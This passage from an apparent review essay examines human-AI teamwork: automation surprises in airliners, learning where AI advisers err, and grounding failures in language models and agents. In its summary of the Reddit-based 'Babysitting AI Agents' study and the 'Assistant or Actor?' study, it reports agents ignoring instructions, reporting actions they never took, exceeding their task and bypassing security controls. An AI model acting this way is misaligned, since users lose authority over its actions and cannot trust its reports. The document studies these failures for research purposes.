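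These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves. They also did not examine what happens as the same machine becomes more autonomous. If a person keeps overruling an AI that is usually right, one remedy is to leave the decision to the AI, which would be a gain from autonomy. Another is to help the person recognise when the AI is likely to be wrong, which would be a gain from mutual understanding. The average loss is compatible with both. A person and an AI together can also do worse than the AI alone but better than the person alone.

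More recent studies of automation levels focus on what might cause performance to fall. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, conducted a meta-analysis because earlier studies of partly automated cars disagreed, for example on whether workload was similar to that of manual driving. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* examines workload and trust in people following emergency procedures in a simulator while doing a second task. Overload, inattention and misplaced trust could all harm a team's work, but researchers still have to measure whether that work gets worse.

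The studies of AI partners from 2025 and 2026 measure results, but none of them gives one capable agent progressively more autonomy in a team. In the Minecraft and *Overcooked* experiments, Laidlaw's and Zhang's groups compared agents that had learned in different ways. Kirgis and colleagues gave their AI researchers a great deal of autonomy but no human partner.

### An experiment that could settle the question

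The block game would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers could keep the four levels of autonomy and add a second version of each agent that announces its choices and accepts corrections. Teams would play with both versions, sometimes under a strict order of colours and sometimes under none, to vary how interdependent the work is. The researchers would also time the agents working without people.

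If the limit claim is right, team performance should peak and then fall as autonomy rises, mainly when the agents are silent and the order is strict. If performance keeps rising under those conditions, the claim is wrong about this kind of work. If agents without people outperform all the mixed teams, the claim could still be true, but it would be a poor reason to limit autonomy here.

If each person in such an experiment played ten rounds in every condition, the chance variation that affected the original study's results would largely average out. On the same assumptions as before, about 45 people would then be enough to detect a 30-second difference between two levels of autonomy. Detecting whether communication reduced the fall by 30 seconds would take about 90, because this means comparing one difference with another. The researchers would have to vary the order of the conditions, because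 people would improve with practice.

A second stage would give professionals a task that matters to them, such as maintaining a large program with a language-model agent while colleagues change the requirements. Like the proposed comparison of adaptive and consistent machines, it would need to run for weeks and count the time people spend checking and correcting the agent's work. It should also include a few unannounced errors by the agent, so that researchers could measure routine performance and recovery from errors separately.

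The hardest part would be making the communicative agent no more capable than the silent one. An agent that accepts corrections also learns from the person, and may do better simply because it knows more. The researchers could address this by testing the two directions of communication separately, with one agent that only reports its choices and another that only receives information. That would also show whether the person's ignorance of the machine or the machine's ignorance of the person harms team performance more.

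## Whether people can predict what the machine will do

The agent in the block game was hard to follow because it gave no information about its choices. People can also mispredict a machine that follows a fixed rule, if a human colleague would have acted differently in its place. The best-known demonstration of this comes from airline pilots.

### A late change of runway

In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied pilots on full simulated flights in the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time. Klein and colleagues describe one event from the study.

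A pilot preparing to descend receives a clearance to land on runway 24L, with altitude limits for several points along the way. He enters all of this in the flight software. The controller then moves him to the parallel runway, 24R, because of an equipment failure. The altitude limits still apply, so the pilot changes only the runway. The software accepts the new runway and begins to act on it, but it also deletes the altitude limits, because its designers had made each new entry replace the previous one.

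The pilot gets no message that the limits have been deleted. The only sign is that two indications, shown while the limits are stored, disappear from the display. To catch the problem, he has to notice that they are missing when he has no particular reason to look for them.

Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or never understood that the software had deleted the limits. The other 14 noticed, but 12 of them did so too late to keep the aircraft from breaking the limits, so only two of the 18 stayed within them. A pilot who had predicted the deletion could have entered the limits again.

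A competent human co-pilot who heard about the change of runway would have kept the limits, or at least spoken up before discarding them, because both pilots would know that the limits still applied. This is an inference, since the study did not test a human in the software's place.

Pilots and researchers call such events automation surprises. Sarter and Woods saw them as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines, not simply as pilots' failings. They also saw more situations on this newer kind of aircraft in which pilots could intervene late or not at all, and thought the aircraft's greater autonomy might be one reason.

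Pilots still have to deal with late changes of runway. A bulletin from NASA ASRS, which collects safety reports from flight crews, describes a business jet approaching Los Angeles. The jet's software needed a runway to load the arrival procedure, but the controllers had not assigned one yet, so the crew guessed 25R. The controllers then assigned 24R. Within about a minute of changing the runway in the software, the captain began checking the altitude restrictions against the chart.

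Some current equipment still discards a pilot's earlier work in this situation. According to Garmin's *Updating the Arrival Runway* (2026), changing the runway deletes any edits the pilot has made to the arrival's waypoints, such as an added holding pattern. This is defensible because the new procedure may use different waypoints. Pilots who know the rule can predict the deletion, but they have to learn the rule from the manual, because they would predict wrongly if they reasoned from what a colleague would do.

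### Imagining oneself in the machine's place

People can often predict what a colleague will do by imagining themselves in the colleague's position, because colleagues usually organise a task in much the same way. The pilot thought of the altitude limits as conditions on his descent, whichever runway he used, but the software treated them as part of an entry that a new entry would replace. When he asked himself what he would do in its place, he assumed that it knew what the limits were for.

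One solution is a more adaptable machine that works out which instructions still matter, but the more a machine adapts, the harder it is to predict. Klein and colleagues add that operators may stop adjusting their own habits to such a machine, because it is confusing when both sides change at once.

The runway case shows that this trade-off does not always hold. The software was not adaptable at all and did the same thing every time, yet it still surprised nearly everyone. A more adaptable program that kept the limits would have surprised the pilots less.

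Adaptation can make a machine harder or easier to predict, depending partly on what the person needs to foresee. An autopilot that compensates for a fault without alerting the pilot constantly changes its control movements, but it keeps the flight path predictable for as long as it can compensate. This helps a pilot who only needs to know the path. Adaptation is more likely to cause trouble when other people have to plan around the individual movements, or when the machine is adapting to a purpose it has incorrectly inferred.

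### Learning where a machine errs

Someone who takes advice from a machine mainly needs to predict its mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to study how people learn to do this. Workers check objects on an assembly line for defects, and an artificial adviser called Marvin recommends a verdict on each one. Workers earn 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They can also press a button that gives the right answer but earns them nothing.

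If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a worker who accepts every recommendation will earn nothing on average. Workers cannot learn to spot defects themselves, because the game assigns defects at random. They can make money only by learning which objects Marvin gets wrong.

One worker had an adviser that erred on all small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before realising that colour made no difference. She made most of her bad decisions in about the first 45 rounds. People generally did better when the adviser's errors followed a simple rule and when the rule had no exceptions. They did worse when each object had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not trying, so the results may exaggerate how well people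 learn.

A worker's knowledge of these errors can become useless when the machine changes. Bansal and colleagues tested this with the same game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), and their results support Gal and Grosz's warning about updates. Halfway through 150 rounds, they replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. When the new version only corrected old errors, the workers earned more. When it also made errors on objects that the old version had got right, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had not improved.

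This can happen because of how workers are paid. A worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin errs accepts the 80% of recommendations that are right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new version errs on only 15% of objects, but all of them are objects on which she has learned to trust Marvin. If she keeps to her old rule, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones in every 100 objects, and her average earnings fall to 0.2 cents per object. If she learned the new errors perfectly, she would earn 3.4 cents. The update can therefore raise her earnings by at most 0.2 cents per object, but it can lower them by 3 cents until she learns the new errors.

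Machine-learning updates often make a program more accurate overall but wrong in some cases it used to get right. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data made every program more accurate, but the new versions were right in only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right. Penalising new errors during training preserved more of the old correct answers, at first with little loss of accuracy. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, by the same researchers, argues that predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in accuracy.

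These programs were simple classifiers, and nobody could describe a language model's errors by shape and colour. The experiments still show that a machine's usefulness to a partner depends on which cases it gets wrong and whether those cases stay the same, as well as on its accuracy.

### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a language model on every question, so people judge it from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such judgements for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate.

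Participants generalised in consistent ways that a small language model could learn to predict. Seeing a wrong answer was more likely to change their minds than seeing a right one. But their generalisations were often wrong. For example, Llama-2, a model of the time, solved a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions, then got an almost identical one wrong. A person who solved the first would almost certainly have solved the second.

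As a result, a more capable model can be worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Someone who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may conclude that it is good at mathematics generally and give it easier calculus problems, which it will get wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then tested eight real models and concluded that larger ones did worse when mistakes had serious consequences, but their evidence for this is weak. On their strictest measure, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and a much smaller model scored 0.392, where a higher score means that people's expectations were a better guide. That measure mostly reflects how doubtful people would be about questions that a model gets wrong. The two scores imply that people would have given either model a little over a 60% chance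 of answering such questions correctly. So people were poor at foreseeing either model's errors, and only slightly worse with GPT-4. Vafa and colleagues also had to estimate these expectations with a statistical model of people's survey answers.

More recent studies have followed people's expectations over a series of tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 people to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. For each item, participants could answer themselves or leave it to what looked like a single AI system. The researchers had scripted the system's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. After each item, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the system was to get the next one right.

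They moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They also carried expectations from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher someone's estimate was at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues consider this carry-over irrational, because in their experiment the system's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the next. Outside the experiment, a model that is good at one kind of work is often good at another, so some carry-over may be sensible. The slow learning is more worrying, because participants saw the right answer every time, whereas someone who asks an agent for a travel plan may never find out that there was a better one.

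Even experience with a machine may be an unreliable guide to what it will do. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares what people expected before using a chatbot, for example to reproduce a picture, with how they judged the result afterwards. According to the study, their judgments reflect their expectations more than the chatbot's performance. If so, a user who expects too much may not notice the failures that should lower her expectations.

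### Agents that do more than their users expected

Agents raise a further problem because users have to predict how an agent will do a job as well as whether it will succeed. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. The students knew about AI, but most had little experience of delegating work to it. They could not see beforehand what steps the agent planned to take. When they were dissatisfied, it was because the agent had done things they would not have authorised, not because it had made errors. The study calls this dissatisfaction "delegation regret".

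In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed catalogue of such experiences. They started with 163,487 posts about AI agents and language models from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, leaving out those where it lacked the ability to do the task. They drew up initial categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to search up to a tenth of the collection for kinds of failure they had missed, and ended with 23 categories.

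A language model then applied the categories to all the posts and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 of them. In a check against human judgement on 95 posts, about 95% of the labels it assigned were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures that people had identified. The largest categories were:

- running on without making progress (15.4% of the failures)
- ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%)
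- departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%)
- reporting actions that the agent had not taken (10.3%)
- using far more time or money than the task needed (9.1%)
- doing work outside the task (7.5%)

These percentages show what people complain about on Reddit, not how often agents fail. To find out what users had actually experienced, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who used agents regularly. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. Each participant then read a short scenario for five of the categories, and at least one person recognised every category. The number of people who had experienced a failure bore almost no relation to its share of the Reddit reports:

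| Failure | Share of Reddit failures | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Overconfidence | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Giving way to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

Participants thought that more serious kinds of failure would also be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). For example, they rated bypassing security controls as the most severe and did not expect to notice it easily. But they were judging written scenarios, and nobody tested whether they would detect the failures. People may also consider a failure more serious because it is hard to notice.

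People who had experienced a given kind of failure rated it less serious than others did, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned to cope with it. One participant, for example, now checks every change an agent makes instead of trusting its summary. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so the least noticeable ones are probably missing from both the posts and the survey.

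Mittal and colleagues catalogued many ways agents surprise the people they work for, but they did not count the tasks that went as expected, so the catalogue cannot show how well people predict agents overall.

### Limits that hold even when predictions fail

A person can rule out some surprises without understanding the machine. Klein and colleagues describe externally enforced policies that even a faulty or malicious agent cannot exempt itself from. In the runway case, such a policy could have kept the aircraft within every altitude limit the pilot had entered until he cancelled that limit himself. The aircraft would then have stayed within the limits even if he was wrong about what the software had stored.

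Restricting which files, accounts and tools an agent may use could prevent many cases of unauthorised action or exposure of private information, and a spending cap could stop an agent that runs on pointlessly. In Mittal and colleagues' classification, the categories that such limits might address account for about 41% of the Reddit failures. This is a rough and optimistic estimate of what limits could achieve, because stopping an agent does not finish its job, and an agent can do unwanted work in a file it has permission to change. Limits also do little about an agent that is overconfident or reports work it never did.

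Someone also has to think of the rule beforehand. It is easy to forbid an agent to delete a database, but the pilots had no reason to ask for a rule against discarding their altitude limits, because they did not know the software might do that. General rules about outcomes, such as staying within every altitude limit, are therefore more useful than lists of forbidden actions.

Limits that are too loose prevent little, but tightening them too far makes the agent keep stopping to ask for approval. Some researchers have proposed adjusting the limits automatically as circumstances change. The person then has to predict how the limits will change, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

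Limits on a machine's behavior mostly help people predict what it will not do. A warehouse worker may know that a robot will stay out of her aisle, but if her plans depend on which shelf it empties next, she still needs the robot to tell her.

### Signals of what a machine can do

People could also better predict what a machine will do if they knew how reliable it was at a particular kind of task. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed giving users short descriptions of how a system performs on different groups of cases. For instance, a doctor might learn that a program is less accurate for elderly patients.

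Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes a way to produce such information automatically. It uses records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one:

1. A program sorts the requests into 30 types according to their meaning.
2. For each type, it calculates how often each model won its comparisons and how often people declared a tie.
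3. When a user makes a new request, the system shows her which type it thinks this is, and she can correct it.
4. It gives the job to the model that wins most often at that type and explains why.
5. If ties are common for that type, it takes extra care, for example by asking the user a question or having a second model check the work.

Gu found that knowing the type of request helped to predict which model would win, so a model's strengths vary with the task. But Gu did not test whether the signals help people decide what to delegate. The signals may also measure the wrong thing, since a model can win 70% of its comparisons on tax questions and still get half of them wrong if its rivals are worse or people cannot recognise the right answer. A tie can mean that the request was ambiguous, or that it was easy and both models did well. The records cover only answers to single requests, so they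 give little evidence of whether an agent will stay within its instructions during a long job.

Asking the machine how likely it is to succeed seems simpler, but its estimate may be too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from three families estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model was overconfident. If a model overestimated its chances by the same amount on every task, say, 20 percentage points, a user could learn to subtract that amount. Overconfidence would be more harmful if it were greatest on the tasks the model was most likely to fail.

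An AI's explanations do not necessarily help people judge when it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports experiments with more than 1,500 participants, in which people who saw an AI's explanations did no better than people who saw only how confident it was. The explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong, apparently because they made people more likely to agree with it in both cases.

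### Whether people can keep up

None of the recent studies asked people to predict which jobs a current agent would complete and then compared the predictions with the results. In Mittal and colleagues' data, the share of failures in which agents did not follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% over the 18 months, while the share that involved wasted resources or stopping at the wrong time rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that people were giving agents larger jobs as the agents became better at following instructions. But when one share falls, others must rise, so these figures do not show whether agents surprised people less often.

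To test this directly, researchers would follow people for several months while they used agents for their own work. Before each job, participants would estimate the chance of success and say what they expected the agent to change, send or spend. The researchers would repeat this with increasingly capable models and include an unannounced update.

A test of whether people can predict what a machine will do should measure how many of its failures and unwanted actions they foresee, and how many false alarms they raise. Counting correct predictions is not enough. If an agent succeeds at 98% of its jobs, someone who always predicts success will be right 98% of the time but foresee none of the failures.

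People are keeping up with new models if they foresee at least as large a share of each model's failures as they did of the previous model's, without more false alarms, and if longer jobs do not bring more unexpected actions. They also need to relearn an updated model's weaknesses before the next update arrives. They are falling behind if their predictions get worse with each new model, or are no better than assuming the model's average success rate.

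A newer agent might be the better partner even if its user is worse at predicting its failures. Suppose an older agent fails at 10% of its jobs and its user foresees half of the failures, while a newer one fails at 2% and she foresees none. The newer agent surprises her in only two jobs out of 100 instead of five. That advantage would disappear if she trusted it with jobs in which each failure did more than two and a half times as much damage as one of the older agent's.

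## Whether people and machines can establish and repair common ground

Predicting a partner wrongly may do no harm if one of them notices the misunderstanding and they repair it in time. People do most of this repair by talking. Language models can talk too, so this may be the part of the claim about limits that recent progress has made most outdated.

### The joint action ladder

Klein and colleagues use an idea of Clark's, the joint action ladder, to show how many things have to go right before a message achieves anything. Suppose someone emails her co-author to suggest a phone call about their paper. He has to climb four rungs:

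1. He attends to the message. This fails if a virus has disabled his email.
2. He perceives what it contains. He may open it in a hurry and never read the details.
3. He understands it.
4. He acts on it, for example by replying.

Evidence that a message succeeded at a higher level is also evidence that it succeeded at the lower ones. If the recipient of an email replies that he is free tomorrow afternoon, the sender can conclude that he received, read and understood it, because he could hardly have written that reply otherwise. Clark calls this downward evidence. Inferring upward is risky, because people may not read an email they were sent, or may read it without understanding it. People still make upward inferences constantly, because they would get little done if they confirmed every message.

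Downward evidence is also weak when someone who had misunderstood would have acted the same way. A bare "OK" is weak evidence for this reason, unlike the reply about tomorrow afternoon. The problem matters more with machines, which can respond suitably for reasons that have little to do with what the person meant.

### How silence confirms a mistake

Klein and colleagues describe a breakdown that they found again and again in their studies of teams:

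1. A believes that B knows something.
2. B does not know it, and does not know that he is supposed to.
3. B therefore does not ask.
4. A takes the lack of a question as a sign that B knows.

A interprets B's later words and actions in light of this false belief. If something looks odd, A finds an explanation for it, which distorts A's understanding further. Often they discover the mistake only after something has gone wrong.

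They call their main example the Viennese Waltz. Gary had given a talk in Scotland, and someone asked him to repeat it in Vienna. He could not go, but his colleague Dave agreed to take his place if Dave did not have to prepare anything. Gary asked Veronica, his production associate, to give Dave the Scotland presentation. By "presentation", Gary meant everything he had used, including the handouts for an exercise. Veronica thought he meant the slide file, so she sent that, and Dave confirmed that he had received it. The day before Dave left, Gary was surprised to find him under pressure because he still had gaps to fill. When they went through the slides one by one, Gary asked where the exercise materials were, but Dave knew nothing about them.

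Nobody had ignored a message, and every confirmation was true. Veronica had acted on Gary's request, but sending the slides fit both meanings of the word, so it could not reveal the misunderstanding. Klein and colleagues doubt that a habit of reporting back would have helped, because Veronica would have mentioned the handouts only if she had wondered about them, and then she would have asked. They think Gary could best have prevented the problem by explaining his purpose, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna.

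The same thing can happen with a software agent. Suppose a manager tells an agent to move the company's monthly reports to a new server, "the same way as last time". She remembers that last time a colleague also added the new location to the nightly backup. He did this by hand and left no record, so the agent finds only a record of the move and has no reason to ask about backups. It copies the files, checks that they open and reports that the job is finished. The manager assumes the agent would have asked if it had any doubts, so she concludes that it has taken care of the backup. She doesn't discover that the backup is missing until a disk fails.

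She is less likely than Gary to catch the mistake in time. Gary noticed that Dave looked overworked, but an agent gives no such sign and may finish within minutes. She could still use Gary's remedy, though. If she had said that the company must be able to recover the reports after the move, a capable agent might have checked the backup without knowing what happened last time.

Asking a question does not always help, because the two parties can understand the question differently. In a flight simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, an airline crew faced a leak from the fuel tank in one wing but suspected a faulty gauge. The captain realised that a real leak would make the wing lighter and the aircraft harder to handle, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The first officer was working hard to keep the aircraft level, but he said no because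 he assumed that the others knew about the leak and were asking whether he could cope. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

### A photocopier and a desert rover

In the early 1980s Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, studied a photocopier that customers found too complicated. She spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices, then filmed people using the same machine with a computerised help system meant to give each user the right instruction at the right time.

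Each display listed several steps and ended with an action that the machine could detect, such as closing a cover. When the user did this, the next display appeared. The system also worked backwards from the last step of a job to find which conditions the user had already met. It could then skip instructions she no longer needed, which made it seem responsive.

But the machine could detect only a few of the user's actions. It had no access to what she said or her efforts to work out which part of the copier an instruction referred to. If she closed the cover, the system proceeded as if she had put a document underneath. Yet she had reason to take a new display as confirmation that she had done everything on the previous one correctly, including the steps the machine could not check. In effect she was relying on downward evidence, but the machine responded to the closed cover whether or not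 she had followed the instructions.

People are also very good at finding sense in a partner's responses. Suchman described an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random. The students still found a consistent line of advice in the answers, and when two answers conflicted, they concluded that the counsellor had changed his mind or had a deeper reason. So people's feeling that a partner has understood them is weak evidence that it has.

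When a robot makes more of its own decisions, people have different problems understanding it. In *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) reported two years of observing scientists in Pittsburgh who relied on data from a rover to look for life in Chile's Atacama Desert. When the rover had little autonomy, the scientists mostly lacked information about its surroundings and circumstances. When it had more, they had trouble understanding why it had acted as it did. For example, if an expected picture didn't arrive from a rover with little autonomy, they might wonder what had happened to it. With a more autonomous rover, they might wonder whether it had decided that the picture was not worth taking.

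This was an observational study of one project, so it cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of other changes over the two years. It does suggest that adding autonomy changes what information people need, so designers will have to revisit the problem afterwards.

Two of the researchers and a colleague later tried a remedy, a program that stood in for the robot and gave users feedback on their plans before the robot carried them out (*Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks*, Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008). People who had this feedback did better on an exploration task, worked more efficiently and had a more accurate idea of what the robot could do. Such early feedback is especially valuable when users would otherwise not learn until the next day that the robot had misunderstood them.

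### How often language models check

Language models can receive far more of what a person says than Suchman's photocopier could, but that does not mean they check whether they have understood it. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations from each of three settings: emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. They gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader and had it write the next message. They then counted three kinds of grounding act: asking what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what someone had said.

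The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain such an act. In the support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in about 3% of their messages and a follow-up question in 28%. The model never asked for clarification and asked a follow-up question in 11% of its messages. Adding an instruction to the prompt raised its follow-up rate to 42%, but it still often asked at different points than people did.

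Shaikh and colleagues concluded that part of the cause was preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people rate highly. People may prefer getting an immediate answer to being asked a question. When they compared two versions of the Mistral model, the evidence for this was mixed. The version with preference training asked fewer follow-up questions (16% against 20%) but acknowledged what people had said more often (19% against 12%).

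*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes logs of conversations with OpenAI's models, from Bing Chat and a public collection called WildChat. The models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users asked the models to clarify in 6% of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. The models often covered several possibilities at once instead of asking, and 45% of their turns contained more than the user had reasonably requested.

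In a third set of conversations, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only about 2% of their turns, so the models' similar rate means less than it seems to. However, users corrected the models in 18% of their turns and the human assistants in only 3%. The human assistants had narrower tasks, so the comparison is rough, but they seem to have needed fewer questions because they misunderstood less.

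Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message tried to fix a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% if the previous message had tried to fix one. One failure may lead to the next, or some requests may be harder to get across.

The same researchers built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. About a quarter of the requests needed no question, and for the rest a model was supposed to ask for clarification or follow up. The models they tested averaged 23%, about what a model would score by never asking anything. They correctly handled 96% of the requests that needed no question, but only about 2% of the rest. When a separate program predicted which requests would cause trouble and told a small model when to ask, the small model's score rose to 54%.

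These scores call for some caution because a program chose the requests by predicting how users would react, and its predictions were only moderately better than chance. One of the requests that supposedly called for clarification was "What causes tailbone pain?", which a model can reasonably answer straight away. The program that improved the small model was also trained on the same kind of data as the program that chose the requests, which gave it an advantage it would not have elsewhere.

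### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A partner can make up for asking few questions by adjusting quickly as new information arrives. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 15 models, 600 instructions and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving school maths problems, into small pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

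In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and the last one says that two melt every 15 minutes. Without the last message, the answer would be three hours. Melting removes eight snowballs an hour, which leaves a gain of 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to abandon that answer and start again.

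Laban and colleagues found that models performed an average of 39% worse when an instruction was split across a conversation than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message did about 95% as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting itself did little harm. The drop came mainly from inconsistency. Over ten runs of each conversation, the models' best results fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled. The models tended to propose full solutions too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then stick to their earlier answers. The two reasoning models tested, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better.

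A further experiment shows that the models had difficulty recovering. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93% when it received the whole instruction at once and 59% when it received the instruction in pieces. If the user then repeated everything in one final message, the score rose only to 77%, although the model scored 91% when it saw that message alone. The earlier conversation therefore lowered the score even after the model had all the information, and a user would have done better to start a new conversation and give all the information in one message.

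Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, who can object to a wrong answer as well as supply the next fact. Laban and colleagues think their results underestimate the problem, since real conversations can go off course or end before the user has given all the necessary information. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used patients' actual questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's answer-quality score also fell, from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 afterwards. But patients' later questions may be harder to answer.

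Newer models have improved in some kinds of work. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) made the conversations more realistic by having the simulated user change her mind. Over seven turns she twice added a detail, twice revised one and twice switched to a related task. She might, for example, ask for a restaurant in New York, change this to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. By the last turn the model had all the information in the original problem. The table shows, for four of the nine models, the percentage of problems each solved when given the complete problem and when given the changing conversation.

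| Model | School maths | Database queries | Searching for answers | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |

Under these conditions, successive OpenAI models got much better at software repairs and searching but no better at school maths, although they could solve almost every maths problem when given the whole problem at once. One possible reason is that a software agent can reread the files, which record the state of the work, while a model solving a maths problem has only the conversation to rely on.

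The software results are also the least certain. They cover only 50 problems, so GPT 5.5's drop amounts to three problems. GPT 5.1 scored zero largely because it reached its limit of 100 actions per turn, mostly by looking through files, so it may have understood some of the requests. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no drop, but Tack and colleagues had doubled its limit.

Two studies from September 2026 confirm that a model's ability with complete instructions is a poor guide to its ability in conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that all five models it tested did worse when instructions came in pieces, and that ranking the models by skill gave a different order from ranking them by how much they lost. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), letting models look up relevant documents improved their answers but did not remove the decline, and the best lookup method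 had the largest drop.

### When an agent should ask

An agent that acts on a wrong assumption can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on 69 groups of tasks in running computer systems, based on real incidents. Within each group, the correct, safe action stayed the same, but the instructions varied in how clearly they stated the goal, how clearly they identified the target, and how much harm a mistake could do. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous. Signs that a mistake would be more harmful had only a weak effect on their actions.

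People normally want better evidence of understanding when more depends on it, as the callers who repeated telephone numbers did. An agent should do the same. If a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong guess wastes an hour, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 30. If a wrong guess destroys a 40-hour week of work, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,200. An agent that behaves much the same in both cases will ask too often in the first case or too rarely in the second.

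Agents also understand some parts of a request better than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared the information that agents gathered before changing a program with the information they needed. They did best on the purpose and scope of the request and worse on the structure of the code, where Claude Code covered 54.2% of the needed points and Codex 42.0%. Claude Code also identified 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, but 41.6% of those about constraints and how to check the result.

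The weakest areas include conventions that team members would usually know already and so might not think to mention. The Viennese Waltz fits this pattern. The request was clear enough, and the trouble came from something one party considered too obvious to say.

### Briefing an agent for months of work

People who expect an agent to miss unstated requirements can try to write everything down. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 16 professionals with extensive experience of AI tools that work for long periods. They asked them to choose a project that would take several months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes for each.

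The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the colleague 175. Participants mostly told the colleague what the goal was and why it mattered, and let the colleague decide how to reach it. They gave the AI detailed lists of what to produce, and half of them told it which sources to use. Many also required it to stop and report. One designer wanted a daily update on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. He then told it to explore as widely as it liked, which nobody thought a colleague needed to be told.

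Participants said they expected an AI to follow an instruction literally and miss its purpose. One worried that if he told it to use a database, it would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain. But he trusted a colleague to work out that the project needed something simple.

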